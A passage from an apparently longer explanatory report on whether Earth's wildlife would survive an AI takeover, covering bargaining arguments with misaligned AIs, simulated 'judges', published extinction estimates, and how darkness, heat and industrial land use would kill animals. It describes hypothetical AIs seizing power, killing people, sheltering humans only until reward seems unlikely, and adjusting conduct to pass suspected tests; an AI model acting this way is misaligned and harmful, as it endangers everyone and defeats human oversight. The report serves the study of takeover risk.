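Greenblatt thinks the payment could come from aliens instead of other humans. He imagines three inhabited planets, each with a 50 percent chance of AI takeover, whose people would each give up a thousandth of their future resources to avoid being killed. They agree that any planet that keeps control will pay the AIs on the others to spare the inhabitants. If the risks are independent, at least one planet keeps control seven times out of eight, so the agreement raises everyone's chance of survival from 50 to 87.5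 percent.

Soares objected that competent civilisations would assess their own prospects before joining. People don't share cancer insurance with a lifelong smoker who already has a throat tumour, though they may donate to help him. He also expected failures to be correlated, since a problem too hard for one species might be too hard for most. Greenblatt replied that the members should agree before they know how competent they are. He thought that even in bad cases, more than one in a thousand similar civilisations would probably keep control, and these could cover the rest.

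He cautiously estimated that evolved species control 1 percent of all resources and spend a millionth of that on saving others. That would be worth one part in 100 million of all resources to the AIs, enough to justify a delay of about 55 years if no aliens are nearby, or about four months if aliens are expanding from 100 million light years away. Soares was willing to accept the 1 percent but doubted that species would spend so much on strangers. Members of the pool might also simulate the dead civilisation themselves without dealing with the AI, which would not protect the Earth it had lived on.

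Wild animals could not join such a pool, because its members would protect people who might have done the same for them, and animals could not have made that promise. The people insured might ask for their forests to be included, but then everyone in the pool would have to commit more resources.

### What would the buyers be paying for?

Matolcsi bases all his suggested rewards on how the AI treats people. He would give it ten planets if it left humanity alone, minus a deduction for anyone it killed. He would give it two if it kept only a small free population, or if it killed everyone but ran their uploads. The AI could earn up to ten more for improving Earth in ways that he approved of and the inhabitants didn't really mind. One of his examples is ending animal suffering, so the bonus might go to an AI that remade wild nature. Neither he nor Soares sets a reward for preserving a living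 ocean or a species.

The AI's main promise might still cover nature. The AI is supposed to let people live freely on Earth and, when it makes improvements, to consider what humans in 2024 would have approved of. Most would not have approved of a dead planet with comfortable shelters. The promise would also have to last a billion years, by which time the Sun will be about 10 percent brighter. In one of the climate models described earlier, a runaway greenhouse begins at about that brightness, so the AI would eventually have to shade Earth for people to keep living outdoors.

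An AI unsure of the judges' wishes could protect the biosphere as a precaution. Suppose it thinks there is a 50 percent chance it is in a simulation, and that passing the judges' test is worth one part in ten million of its resources. It also sees a 10 percent chance that the judges would halve the reward if wildlife died. It would then give up as much as 5×10⁻⁹ of its resources to protect wildlife, which is more than three times what it would lose from an eight-year delay with no aliens nearby. If aliens were expanding from 100 million light years away, it would lose nearly 50 times as much from the delay as the wildlife was worth.

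The AI might instead decide that the animals weren't real. Matolcsi would prefer the people and animals in his simulations to have no experiences, or to be played by willing actors, so that nobody suffers for the test. One commenter argued that simulators wouldn't bother to make fish conscious, since fish can't respond to a bribe. An AI that followed this reasoning might disregard wild animals, but that would be risky, because the simulators would want to know how it would treat a real Earth.

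A half-serious exchange about a "Corvid-god" came closest to an argument for wildlife. If human descendants might reward an AI for sparing humans, then the descendants of crows in some other history might reward humans for being kind to crows. The same could go for whales and elephants. Matolcsi agreed that this was a slight extra reason to treat animals well. But he doubted that clever crows would run such tests, because their ancestors had never feared losing the world to primates and wished for someone to protect them. Many humans alive today do fear losing the world to AI, and some might remember that fear.

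Buyers who wanted nature for its own sake might find it easier to recreate it in their own branch. One commenter doubted that he would spend his share of a successful future on saving humans in other branches when he could recreate Earth as a reserve in his own. The people in the other branches would still die, which is a strong objection for anyone trying to save them, but someone who wants rainforests to exist, without caring which ones, has less reason to object. Only a buyer who valued this particular biosphere, with its history and its living animals, would need the AI to preserve the original.

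Even that buyer might not influence the AI soon enough to save the biosphere. Greenblatt noted that an AI would lose most by sparing people during and just after the takeover, when the AI might still be poor at predicting distant agents. If those agents knew that its early choices didn't depend on theirs, they would have no reason to reward those choices. The AI could keep people in shelters while it learned to make better predictions, and kill them later if no reward seemed likely. It couldn't keep forests in shelters, so it would have to protect them before it knew whether anyone would reward it.

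## If humans were killed, would nature survive them?

An AI that had killed everyone would still be there afterwards, competing with wildlife for sunlight and atoms, whereas a nuclear war ends and a virus runs out of people to infect. People who worry that a war or a pandemic might wipe out humanity sometimes take comfort in the thought that nature would recover, as it has after smaller disasters. For example, wolves, elk and wild boar now live among the villages around Chernobyl that people left after the reactor accident of 1986. Many people expect a similar recovery after an AI catastrophe, which is why plex wrote the May 2024 essay on nature's prospects.

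Greenblatt objected in the comments that a takeover probably wouldn't kill everyone, and that the essay was too confident. plex answered that this was a separate question. The essay was only about whether nature would survive if an AI did kill everyone.

### The odds that plex and Cotton-Barratt gave

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who also writes about the risks of advanced AI, thought plex's conclusion was plausible but not clear. Many people value conservation, and it might be a fairly simple goal to give an AI, so an AI that was only somewhat misaligned could still have some version of that goal. He accepted that such an AI would probably keep some people alive too. But he could also imagine an AI too weak to be sure of taking power unless it killed everyone. That AI might leave nature alone, because nature would threaten it much less than people would.

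plex still thought that an AI that wiped out humans would not leave nature intact by default, put the chance of nature surviving at less than 0.1 percent, and asked Cotton-Barratt for his own odds. He said about 1 percent. Part of that came from doubts about his own reasoning, and he wasn't confident that plex's figure was too low.

Cotton-Barratt gave a very different answer for an AI that wiped out most humans but not necessarily all, putting nature's chances of survival in the tens of percentage points. In most of the cases he had in mind, the AI kept a small number of people. He thought many people imagine something like this when they talk about AI causing human extinction, even though it isn't literally extinction.

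A few survivors make such a difference mainly because their survival would be evidence about the AI. Keeping a few thousand people alive would take so few resources that an AI with even a faint wish to preserve living things would probably do it. If nobody is left, the AI probably had no such wish, which would have been nature's best hope. Survivors would suggest that something restrained the AI, and the same restraint might protect wildlife.

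This inference is weaker for an AI that killed people to win a conflict, because it might have cared about them slightly and still thought the killing necessary. But such an AI would gain little by hunting down the last few thousand people on remote islands. If it could find them all, it could probably have left them alone safely. Human extinction would therefore be uninformative about the AI's wishes only if the cause was indiscriminate, such as an engineered virus that spread further than necessary.

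### How people and wildlife could meet different fates

If an AI saw people as a possible threat and killed them with a virus that infected only humans, wildlife might do better for a while because fishing and the expansion of farmland would stop. Jo_🔸 (2025), in *Poll*, asked readers whether the next existential catastrophe would probably end all animal sentience on Earth. Michael Dickens thought there was about an 80 percent chance that an AI that killed all humans would also kill all sentient animals. He wrote that animals are less likely to interfere with the AI's goals but are still made of atoms.

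Another respondent to Jo_🔸 thought that many animals would survive in remote places such as Pitcairn Island or the deep ocean, because an AI could almost always get more material by mining the Moon or the asteroids instead. That is a reasonable point about mining, but waste heat and darkness would reach Pitcairn even if the AI never went there. Tyler John at first thought that some deep-sea animals might survive even a very thorough AI expansion. He changed his mind after David Manheim argued that the AI would probably take Earth apart for materials to build computers, and wouldn't do it carefully.

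People might also be the only creatures willing to fight for the biosphere. Levin argued in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026) that humans wouldn't passively let industry kill them. If they expected the oceans to boil, they would resist desperately, and would either defeat the AI or give it a reason to exterminate them. If he is right, the AI might have to limit its damage to Earth while people could still resist, but nobody would be left to oppose further industrial expansion once they were dead.

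An AI that valued nature might be dangerous to people because it valued nature. A commenter on Greenblatt's 2025 notes for Redwood Research argued that if an AI's small motives matter, strange ones matter too, including a wish to save the ecosystem or make Earth beautiful in a way that killed everyone. People are the main cause of habitat loss, so an AI with such a goal might decide to remove them. Greenblatt answered that keeping humans alive would take few resources, even for an AI that was doing something else with Earth. An AI devoted to rainforests could move people into a space station and let the forests spread, so this kind of misalignment wouldn't necessarily lead to human extinction.

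Wildlife would have its best chance if the AI never expanded. Greenblatt doesn't think that would help people much, because an AI with little interest in industry could still kill them as a side effect of something else. But it could help wild animals a great deal, as long as no rival AI expanded instead.

Nature could also recover if no working AI remained. plex makes an exception for some cases of extreme misuse, in which people kill with AI's help. A group that used AI to design a pandemic, for example, might leave behind no system with goals of its own. An AI could also act too early. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes worried that an AI might start a nuclear war once it judged that it had just enough robots, power and factories to rebuild. If it was wrong, its machines would eventually wear out, leaving only the surviving plants and animals.

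Levin thinks errors like this are more likely than most analyses assume. He argues that when today's AIs defy people, they have usually lapsed into a hallucinating, psychotic or malicious persona, and that a future AI might set out to kill everyone even at great risk to itself. Such an AI might not last long enough to threaten forests. This is a real possibility for the first AI able to kill everyone, but a less convincing one for a superintelligence, which ought to be better at keeping itself running.

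People could also survive a catastrophe that wiped out most wildlife. *Quick polls on AGI doom* (December 2025) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum which outcomes from AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) they would count as doom. In one scenario, the AI overheats Earth while about 1,000 people wait in a bunker, and their descendants later repopulate the planet. In another, it freezes people and thaws them out when Earth has recovered. In a third, about 1,000 people live in a space station permanently. None of the scenarios mentions other species. Earth might become cool enough for people again but still have few animals, unless the AI had saved breeding populations or knew how to recreate them.

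Survivors could protect nature if they had the means. Greenblatt pointed out in his reply to plex that people with even a tiny share of resources could easily preserve some of it. In his later notes for Redwood Research, he added that after a few decades an AI could give humanity a whole star with negligible loss to itself. But people might receive that star decades after the last rainforest had died. They could then fill many habitats, but only with species that someone had already saved.

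Concern for animals might even make saving people harder. Another commenter on Greenblatt's notes imagined an AI that cared about humans, but no more than about whales or chimpanzees. Saving them all would take far more resources than saving people alone, partly because there are many more animals to save and partly because ecosystems are complex. Greenblatt expected an AI to care more about what humans want, but he accepted the point. This would endanger people only if the AI were unwilling to save some species without the others. More likely, it would save the people but not the animals.

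### The published estimates

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that p(doom), the usual shorthand for someone's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe, has no agreed meaning. Some people use it for literal extinction, others for a wider range of disasters, and there is no scientific way to calculate it. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, 21 people said which outcomes they would count as doom, and about 80 percent didn't include humanity losing control to AI. Estimates are therefore comparable only if they cover the same outcomes.

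| Source | Date | Assuming that | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 2023 | AI takes over | Billions of people die | About 50% |
| Greenblatt | 2023 | Misaligned AI takes over | More than 99% of people die | 50% |
| Greenblatt | 2023 | Misaligned AI takes over | Everyone dies | About 33% |
| Greenblatt, revised | After 2023 post | Misaligned AI takes over | More than half of people die | About 40% |
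| Greenblatt, revised | After 2023 post | Misaligned AI takes over | More than 99% of people die | About 20% |
| Greenblatt | 2025 | Misaligned AI takes over | Industrial expansion kills everyone | 15% |
| Greenblatt | 2025 | Misaligned AI takes over | Everyone dies, from any of these causes | About 25% |
| Greenblatt, revised | After 2025 notes | Misaligned AI takes over | Industrial expansion kills more than half of people | About 35% |
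| *Quick polls on AGI doom* | December 2025 | Someone builds AGI | Mass loss of life | 15% (median of 12 answers) |
| Levin | 2026 | No takeover assumed | Everyone dies, or a tiny remnant lives as if in a zoo | 29% |
| Levin | 2026 | AI takes over | Share of people killed, on average | About 89% |
| plex | May 2024 | AI kills everyone | Nature survives | Under 0.1% |
| Cotton-Barratt | May 2024 | AI kills everyone | Nature survives | About 1% |
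| Cotton-Barratt | May 2024 | AI kills most people | Nature survives | Tens of percentage points |
| Dickens | May 2025 | AI kills everyone | All sentient animals die | About 80% |

Only the last four rows concern other species, and all four start from the death of most or all people. None is an estimate of nature's chances after a takeover in general. Writers often include other species in the risk to humans without giving them separate odds. For example, Colbourn (2026), in *AI risk timelines*, calls AGI an extinction risk to all known biological life and then argues about how soon it might arrive.

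In his 2025 notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt shows how he gets to his figures. He thinks there is about an 85 percent chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because it cared about them or because someone else would reward it. He takes off about 20 percent for cases where a small motive isn't enough:

0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.7

That leaves a 30 percent chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity. He cuts this to about 25 percent because the AI might have a stronger motive to spare people, or might not want to expand quickly. Those 25 percentage points include 15 for outcomes in which everyone dies. To those 15 he adds about 4 for AIs that actively want to kill or drastically alter people, and about 5 for killing during the takeover itself, which brings the total chance of extinction close to 25 percent. He expects about half of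 all people to die on average, because many would also die in takeovers that humanity survived.

Greenblatt became somewhat less optimistic in the discussion that followed. He put the chance that an AI would care enough to give up one ten-billionth of its resources for people at about 35 percent. He gave about 75 percent for trade providing enough of an incentive, provided that the AI cared about such trade and nobody offered more for a different outcome. If these were independent, the chance of at least one would be:

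1 − 0.65 × 0.25 ≈ 0.84

That is almost exactly his original 85 percent. But he agreed that the two possibilities are correlated, since a world where kindness is common should have both kinder AIs and more buyers who want people to live. The true combined figure should be lower. A reader on Redwood Research's site accepted much of Greenblatt's reasoning but put the chance of even slight care at no more than 10 to 15 percent. They gave 1 percent to preferences from training, 1 percent to bargains with humans in other branches, and 5 to 10 percent to dealings with aliens.

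Levin disagrees with Greenblatt less about the average death toll than about how widely outcomes vary around it. He observes that most airliner accidents kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. He expects a similar pattern with AI because hospitals, armies and power grids limit deaths until they fail, after which deaths can rise enormously. He gives only an 8 percent chance that between 1 and 99 percent of people die. This figure and his 29 percent for extinction or a tiny remnant of survivors also cover futures without a takeover, so they shouldn't be compared directly with Greenblatt's 25 percent. If nearly all the deaths came from takeovers, Levin's numbers would imply a takeover chance of a little over a third.

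Levin's 29 percent also combines literal extinction with a few people surviving in a zoo, two situations that Cotton-Barratt separates. They may be about equally bad for humanity's future, but on Cotton-Barratt's reasoning they suggest very different prospects for wildlife.

### Testing the lowest figure

Greenblatt's estimates allow a rough check on plex's figure of under 0.1 percent. About 10 of his 25 percentage points for extinction come from the AI wanting people dead or killing them while taking power, which is roughly four extinctions in ten. The rest come from industrial expansion. The table assumes that nature never survives when industrial expansion kills everyone, and shows how often nature would have to survive in the other cases to match each estimate.

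| Estimate of nature's survival after human extinction | Survival needed when industry wasn't the cause |
|---|---|
| plex, under 0.1% | Fewer than 1 case in 400 |
| Cotton-Barratt, about 1% | 1 in 40 |
| Dickens, about 20% | 1 in 2 |

One in 400 seems too confident because it leaves almost no room for an AI that stays small, breaks down, or wants to keep wild places. In plex's favour, an AI that killed everyone for some other reason could still start a large industrial expansion later, and most such AIs would probably have a use for the resources. Dickens's 20 percent looks high for a living planet, but he was estimating the chance that every sentient animal dies, so one surviving population of fish would count as survival. Plex was writing about forests and oceans. A still very low estimate of 1 to 4 percent is easier to defend for nature in that sense.

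### From people to the biosphere

Estimating nature's chances after a takeover means adding up three groups of cases: those where everyone dies, those where most but not all people die, and those where most people live. The table starts from Greenblatt's 25 percent for human extinction. He doesn't say how the remaining 75 percent divides, but death tolls of about 80 percent in the middle row and 12 percent in the last would fit his view that about 35 percent of people would die on average in takeovers that humanity survived. "Nature survives" here covers both an intact Earth and a damaged but living one. The first row uses plex's and Cotton-Barratt's figures for nature's survival, and the survival chances in the other rows are only illustrations.

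| What happens to people | Share of takeovers | Nature survives, pessimistic | Nature survives, optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 25% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Most die, some live | 25% | 10% | 60% |
| Most live | 50% | 30% | 90% |
| **All takeovers** | **100%** | **about 18%** | **about 60%** |

The disagreement between plex and Cotton-Barratt hardly affects the total, because even at 1 percent the first row adds only a quarter of a percentage point. The last row adds between 15 and 45 points, and nobody seems to have published an estimate for it. In the optimistic column, nature has about a 30 percent chance across the first two rows, which fits Cotton-Barratt's other figure. But this requires that an AI that left only a remnant of humanity would leave a living planet in three cases out of five.

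Nature might not survive even if people do, so we shouldn't fill in the last row by assuming that it would. Greenblatt's threshold for saving people is one ten-billionth of the AI's resources. A patient AI would lose that much by delaying for about half a year, which is probably long enough to shelter everyone but may be far too short to spare the biosphere.

A better estimate for the last row would need to include the chance that the AI would accept the longer delay, and the chance that it, or whoever was rewarding it, wanted wild nature and not just living people. It would also need to account for an AI that liked nature but preferred an altered version, and to set a time limit.

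The total also depends on the share of takeovers in each row. If Levin is right that about 89 percent of people would die on average, most takeovers belong in the first two rows, and even the optimistic total would be far below 60 percent. Nature's chances would then depend mostly on why the AI had kept some people alive. An AI that wanted to preserve Earth's creatures might have kept the forests too, but one that wanted a few human specimens to sell or study wouldn't need the forests.

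## How would wild animals die out, and what could remain?

Darkness, heat and the loss of land would each kill wild animals in a different way. Most of the animals at risk would be ones people rarely notice.

### How many animals there are

Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass of wild mammals*, estimated that wild land mammals weigh about 22 million tonnes in total and marine mammals about 39 million. For the land estimate, they combined population reports for 392 species with a model for about 4,400 others. Livestock weigh 630 million tonnes. Bats make up two-thirds of wild land mammals by number, and Scientific American's *All of Humanity Weighs Six Times as Much as All Wild Mammals* puts them at almost 56 billion, which implies about 85 billion wild land mammals. Another method, based on local population densities, gave 55 million tonnes for only 158 species.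 In *Reply to Santini et al*, Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) objected that this method implies unreasonably large populations, with about 85 percent of the mass in ten species.

Bird numbers are also uncertain. *Global abundance estimates for 9,700 bird species* (Callaghan, Nakagawa and Cornwell, 2021) gave a median of about 50 billion birds but a mean of 428 billion, because a few very high possible totals raise the mean. *Difficulties in summing log-normal distributions for abundance and potential solutions* applied other models to the same data to bring the global total closer to the sum of the species estimates.

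Nobody has a good count of fish. Reducing Suffering's *How Many Wild Animals Are There* gives a self-described amateur estimate of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ or more. The top of that range looks more likely. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, estimated that all fish together contain 0.7 billion tonnes of carbon. That implies an average body weight of about 400 grams if there are 10¹³ fish, or about four grams if there are 10¹⁵. Four grams is reasonable given how many small fish live in the dim middle depths of the ocean.

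Almost all the other animals on land live in the soil. *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg, Bar-On et al., 2023) estimates that there are about 10¹⁹ soil arthropods, within a factor of two. Over 95 percent are mites and springtails, so all the ants, termites and beetles in the soil number fewer than 5×10¹⁷. *Soil nematode abundance and functional group composition at a global scale* (van den Hoogen et al., 2019) uses counts from 6,759 soil samples to estimate that there are 4.4×10²⁰ nematodes (tiny worms) in soil worldwide, each weighing less than a millionth of a gram.

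| Group | Number alive | For every human |
|---|---|---|
| Wild land mammals | about 8.5×10¹⁰ | 10 |
| Wild birds | about 5×10¹⁰ | 6 |
| Fish | 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ or more | 1,000 to 100,000 or more |
| Ants, excluding those in trees | 5×10¹⁶ | 6 million |
| Soil arthropods, including ants | 10¹⁹ | 1 billion |
| Soil nematodes | 4.4×10²⁰ | 55 billion |

The table leaves out marine nematodes and small marine crustaceans, which nobody has counted as carefully. A catastrophe could kill every mammal, bird and fish and still leave nearly all of the world's individual animals alive for a time.

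### If the light went out

A complete Dyson swarm would end photosynthesis, although the infrared it gave off might keep much of the ground from freezing. If the swarm doubled every eight months, as in the schedule described earlier, the last tenth of the daylight would disappear in about five weeks. Some forest-floor plants can live on 1 or 2 percent of full sunlight, but that would give them only a few more days.

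The open ocean would run short of food first. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that about one billion tonnes of carbon in its plants and algae supports five billion tonnes in the creatures that eat them, directly or indirectly. The algae can support this much life only because they replace themselves within days. Once they stopped, small drifting animals would begin to starve within weeks, followed by the fish that eat them. Large whales could live on their blubber for months. Antarctic krill have survived more than 200 days without food in laboratories, shrinking as they broke down their own tissue. Deep-sea animals would last longer because they live on dead matter that sinks from above.

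On land there would be far more left to eat. Plants contain about 450 billion tonnes of carbon, roughly eight years of growth by all land plants. But about 70 percent of it is in stems and trunks, which few grazing animals can digest. Shrews and small birds starve within hours or days, so they would die soon after their own food ran out. Deer and antelope would eat the remaining leaves, twigs and bark, then starve over weeks or months. Wolves, vultures and flies would have plenty of carcasses for a while. Snakes and crocodiles use so little energy that some could outlast their prey by a year or more.

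Fungi, termites, wood-boring beetles, mites, springtails and nematodes would have the most food, because a large log can take decades to rot and soils hold more carbon than living plants do. If the ground stayed thawed, the smallest and most numerous land animals could outlive elephants by decades, though in shrinking numbers. If the AI sent most of the swarm's heat elsewhere and Earth froze, they would stop feeding much sooner, but some would survive frozen. Researchers have revived nematodes from Siberian permafrost after about 46,000 years, so a frozen Earth could preserve a few kinds of animal even if the AI made no effort to save them.

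Earth went through a shorter period of darkness 66 million years ago, when an asteroid struck Chicxulub in Mexico and filled the air with dust and soot. About three-quarters of species died out. Using a climate model, Charles Bardeen and colleagues found in 2017 that soot could have stopped photosynthesis for more than a year. Cem Berk Senel and colleagues concluded in 2023 that fine dust could have stopped it for nearly two years.

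Peter Roopnarine and colleagues simulated how prolonged darkness would have affected food webs known from North American fossils. The communities could recover from about 150 days of darkness, but by 200 days some species were going extinct. At around 700 days, about two-thirds to four-fifths of species were gone. The fossils are consistent with the idea that animals survived better if their food came from dead matter. In eastern Montana, roughly nine in ten land-dwelling vertebrate species disappeared, compared with about one in ten freshwater species, probably because rivers and lakes depend heavily on dead plant material washed in from the land.

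The Chicxulub impact is a good guide to only the first two years under a swarm. When the dust from the impact settled, plants grew back from seeds and roots, and the surviving animals spread again. Under a permanent swarm, plants would have no sunlight to grow back in, so the species that survived Chicxulub by waiting out the darkness would die too.

### Food without sunlight

Some animals don't depend on sunlight for food. At hot springs on the deep-sea floor, bacteria get energy by combining hydrogen sulphide from the springs with oxygen. Giant tubeworms have these bacteria inside their bodies and live on what the bacteria make. Movile Cave in Romania, which has been cut off from the surface for millions of years, has a similar food chain that supports about 50 species of invertebrate.

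Both communities still use oxygen that photosynthesis made, but the supply would last a long time. If every living thing died and rotted, the decay would use only about a thousandth of the oxygen in the air. Reactions with rocks and volcanic gases would take millions of years to remove the rest. If ice covered the sea and cut it off from the air, the oxygen dissolved in deep water would probably last many thousands of years, since nearly everything that uses it would have starved.

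Individual vents on some ridges last only decades, so vent animals also depend on their young drifting to new ones. Tubeworm larvae could still do this because they live on their own yolk for about five weeks. But the larvae of some deep-sea mussels feed on plankton and would starve on the way.

Some microbes need neither sunlight nor oxygen. Researchers found one such bacterium nearly three kilometres down in a South African gold mine, living on hydrogen that natural radioactivity in the rock splits from water. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that deep underground microbes make up about 15 percent of all living mass. Some live so slowly that they take thousands of years to renew themselves. Many feed on buried organic matter that photosynthesis produced long ago, but even these microbes could survive for a very long time.

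| Living things | Food in permanent darkness | Oxygen from photosynthesis | Likely survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grazers and their predators | Leftover plants and carcasses | Needed | Weeks to a year or two |
| Small soil animals | Dead wood, fungi and humus | Needed by almost all | Decades or more if the soil stays thawed |
| Vent tubeworms | Bacteria using vent chemicals | Needed | Thousands of years or more |
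| Movile Cave invertebrates | Bacteria using sulphide and methane | Needed | Perhaps millions of years if the cave stays warm and wet |
| Microbes living on hydrogen in rock | Hydrogen from water | Not needed | Perhaps billions of years |

Researchers have also found nematodes deep in South African mines, but the worms need oxygen too. A 2010 study reported tiny animals called loriciferans living permanently without oxygen in Mediterranean mud, though later researchers doubted they were alive there. Even if they were, their food came from sunlit surface waters.

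### If Earth overheated

The deep ocean warms last, so waste heat would kill sea life from the surface downwards, as darkness would. Most animals die at temperatures well below those at which many microbes thrive.

| Organism | Approximate limit |
|---|---|
| Reef corals | Bleach after weeks at 1 °C above their usual summer maximum |
| Humans | About six hours at 35 °C in fully humid air |
| Leaves of tropical trees | Photosynthesis starts to fail at 47 °C |
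| Pompeii worm, which lives at deep-sea vents | Dies at 50 to 55 °C |
| Saharan silver ant | Loses control of its movements at 54 °C |
| The hardiest fungi and algae | Stop growing at about 60 °C |
| The hardiest photosynthetic bacteria | Stop growing at about 73 °C |
| *Methanopyrus kandleri*, a vent microbe | Stops growing above 122 °C |

Wildlife would start disappearing long before average temperatures reached these limits. A mammal can die in a single humid heatwave, and many insects become infertile at temperatures that don't kill them. Animals could move towards the poles or up mountains, but trees and corals can't, and the animals that live in them would lose their homes.

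Warm water holds less oxygen and makes cold-blooded animals need more of it. This is probably one reason why well over three-quarters of marine species died out in the worst known mass extinction, 252 million years ago, when tropical seas warmed by about 10 °C. That warming took thousands of years, but an AI whose factories doubled every year could cause as much within a couple of decades. Fish in cold, deep water might be safe from the heat at first, but they would lose their food as life near the surface died.

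Land animals would probably last longest in high mountains and near the poles, and small ones in cool soil. If industry kept growing, the heat would reach those places too. Once the average surface temperature passed 60 °C, it is hard to see how any animal could live in the open, though many microbes would thrive.

### What it takes to kill a tardigrade

Killing all wild animals is very different from sterilizing Earth, which means killing every living thing. The best-known study of how hard life is to wipe out, *The Resilience of Life to Astrophysical Events* (2017), uses a standard between the two. In it, David Sloan, Rafael Alves Batista and Abraham Loeb asked what natural disaster could kill every tardigrade. Tardigrades are animals less than a millimetre long that can dry out and survive a few minutes at temperatures from close to absolute zero up to about 150 °C. They also tolerate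 hundreds of times the dose of radiation that would kill a person.

Sloan and his colleagues reasoned that the sea would protect some tardigrades from almost anything, so a disaster would have to boil the oceans to kill them all. Only about a dozen known asteroids and dwarf planets are heavy enough to do this, and none is on course to hit Earth. An exploding star would have to be within about 0.14 light years, but the nearest star after the Sun is more than four light years away. The chance of any such event before the Sun dies is tiny.

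That result is reassuring about asteroids and other sudden events, after which the Sun would still shine and survivors could find food. It can't be carried over to an AI, which could block sunlight or heat Earth for as long as it wanted. Tardigrades are also much less hardy when they aren't dried out. In a 2020 experiment on one of the toughest species, half of the active animals died within a day at about 37 °C. Most tardigrades eat plants, algae, microbes or small animals, so permanent darkness would starve many of them even if the sea didn't warm.

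Full sterilization would take far longer than killing the tardigrades. Rock gets about 25 °C hotter with every kilometre of depth, so it now reaches 122 °C, the limit for known microbes, about four kilometres down. If Earth's surface stayed at 100 °C, microbes could eventually survive only in the top kilometre or so. If it stayed above 122 °C, no known microbe could survive at any depth once the heat had spread. But heat would need about 30,000 years to travel one kilometre through rock and half a million to travel four. An AI could therefore kill Earth's animals with heat within a generation, but bacteria could survive beneath its factories for tens of thousands of years unless it took the planet apart.

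### If machines took the land

Even if an AI kept industry's heat low and didn't block sunlight from reaching Earth, it could still cover the land with panels, mines and factories. Animals would then disappear place by place, while those outside the cleared areas lived in a fairly normal climate. Bar-On and colleagues report that human activity has already cut the mass of plants roughly in half and the mass of wild mammals to about a sixth. Mammal mass probably fell further because people also hunted mammals, which an indifferent AI would have no reason to do.

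The number of animals would fall roughly in proportion to the land lost, but species would disappear more slowly. Ecologists often estimate the number of species as S = cAᶻ, where A is the area, c depends on the region and z is usually around 0.25. The table assumes that animals are spread evenly and that each remaining area can support itself.

| Natural land left | Individual animals left | Species left eventually |
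|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 84% |
| 10% | 10% | 56% |
| 1% | 1% | 32% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 18% |

These figures are rough, and ecologists argue over how well the relation predicts extinctions. Some species live only in one valley and would die out if it were destroyed, while others could survive for generations in fragments too small to sustain them indefinitely. Callaghan and colleagues estimate that 1,180 bird species have fewer than 5,000 individuals each, so a few mines in the wrong habitats could wipe out some of these species without noticeably reducing the total number of birds.

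How long most land animals survived would depend heavily on where the AI built first. Rosenberg and colleagues found about 200,000 soil arthropods per square metre in northern forests, compared with about 1,000 in deserts and dry scrub. Deserts are also sunny, and ordinary solar panels on desert and dry scrub could support nearly six doublings of humanity's energy use. An AI that started there for its own convenience would spare most land animals for several years. If the area it covered kept doubling, though, the last doubling would take half of all the land it ever covered. If the area doubled every year, a forest that had lost only half its area by one spring could be gone by the next.

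Marine animals would fare better than land animals. According to Bar-On and colleagues, most of the world's animal mass is marine, and the sea produces about as much new plant matter each year as the land. Sea turtles, seals and seabirds would lose their beaches, and polluted rivers would damage the coasts, but open-ocean fish and whales could survive the loss of nearly every forest.

### What an AI might keep

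An AI with some restraint could choose which parts of nature to keep. By the calculation in the table, a reserve on 1 percent of Earth's land would save about a third of land species. Well-chosen places could save more, since many species live in a few regions such as Madagascar and the tropical Andes. Large predators would be harder to keep because each needs a lot of room. A population of a few dozen tigers would also become inbred unless the AI moved animals between reserves.

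Enclosed habitats would need constant management. In 1991, eight people sealed themselves for two years inside Biosphere 2, a glass complex in Arizona with its own small rainforest, savanna and ocean, covering just over a hectare. Soil microbes used up oxygen faster than the plants replaced it, and the oxygen content of the air fell from 21 percent to about 14 percent before the managers pumped in more. Nineteen of the 25 vertebrate species died out, as did all the pollinating insects, while ants and cockroaches thrived. A superintelligence would surely do better, and on a larger scale, but the experiment shows how easily an enclosure can lose the animals its builders wanted while others survive.

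Frozen cells would take up much less room. The San Diego Zoo's collection holds living cells from over 1,000 kinds of animal, and in 2020 scientists used cells frozen in 1988 to clone a black-footed ferret, with a domestic ferret carrying the clone. Scientists also cloned the extinct Pyrenean ibex in 2003, using a goat as the mother, but the kid died within minutes. Cloning still depends on a close living relative to supply the egg and the womb. An AI that kept only frozen cells would have to invent replacements for both and store gut microbes as well.

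A superintelligence might instead keep nature but redesign it to reduce suffering. Drescher imagines ecosystems with little plant growth, inhabited mainly by long-lived animals that have few young, and by creatures with simple nervous systems. A proposal on HedWeb, a site about using biotechnology to abolish suffering, would turn predators into plant-eaters. Contraceptive vaccines and gene drives, which spread a genetic change quickly through a population, would limit animal numbers in place of hunger and predation. AI would watch over every cubic metre of the planet, a very large task given that an average square metre of land has about three million nematodes beneath it.

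Writers disagree about whether the end of wild animals would be a loss. Some think most wild lives contain more suffering than pleasure, so an end to that suffering would be a gain. Reducing Suffering observes that people with this view may prefer fewer wild animals. Others consider the loss of so many animals' lives, and of whole species, a grave harm.

### Evolution on a computer

Animals might also continue in simulations, even if none were left alive. Drescher suggests that an AI might replay evolution to learn what values other intelligent species tend to have, so that it could prepare to trade or fight with the AIs they built. The calculation covers the last 500 million years and starts from an estimate that just under 10³⁷ neurons have existed in all the animals of that time. An average lifespan of 10⁴ seconds, or under three hours, allows for the huge numbers that die young. Each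 neuron takes 10⁷ computing operations per second to simulate:

10³⁷ neurons × 10⁴ seconds × 10⁷ operations per second = 10⁴⁸ operations

Drescher assumes that a complete Dyson swarm could perform 10⁴² operations per second, so one run would take 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days (Drescher gives three weeks). Since evolution might turn out differently each time, the AI could want many runs. A million runs would take about 30,000 years and contain as much animal life as Earth's biosphere would in 500 trillion years. If the AI had to simulate molecules as well, a single run would take around 30 million years.

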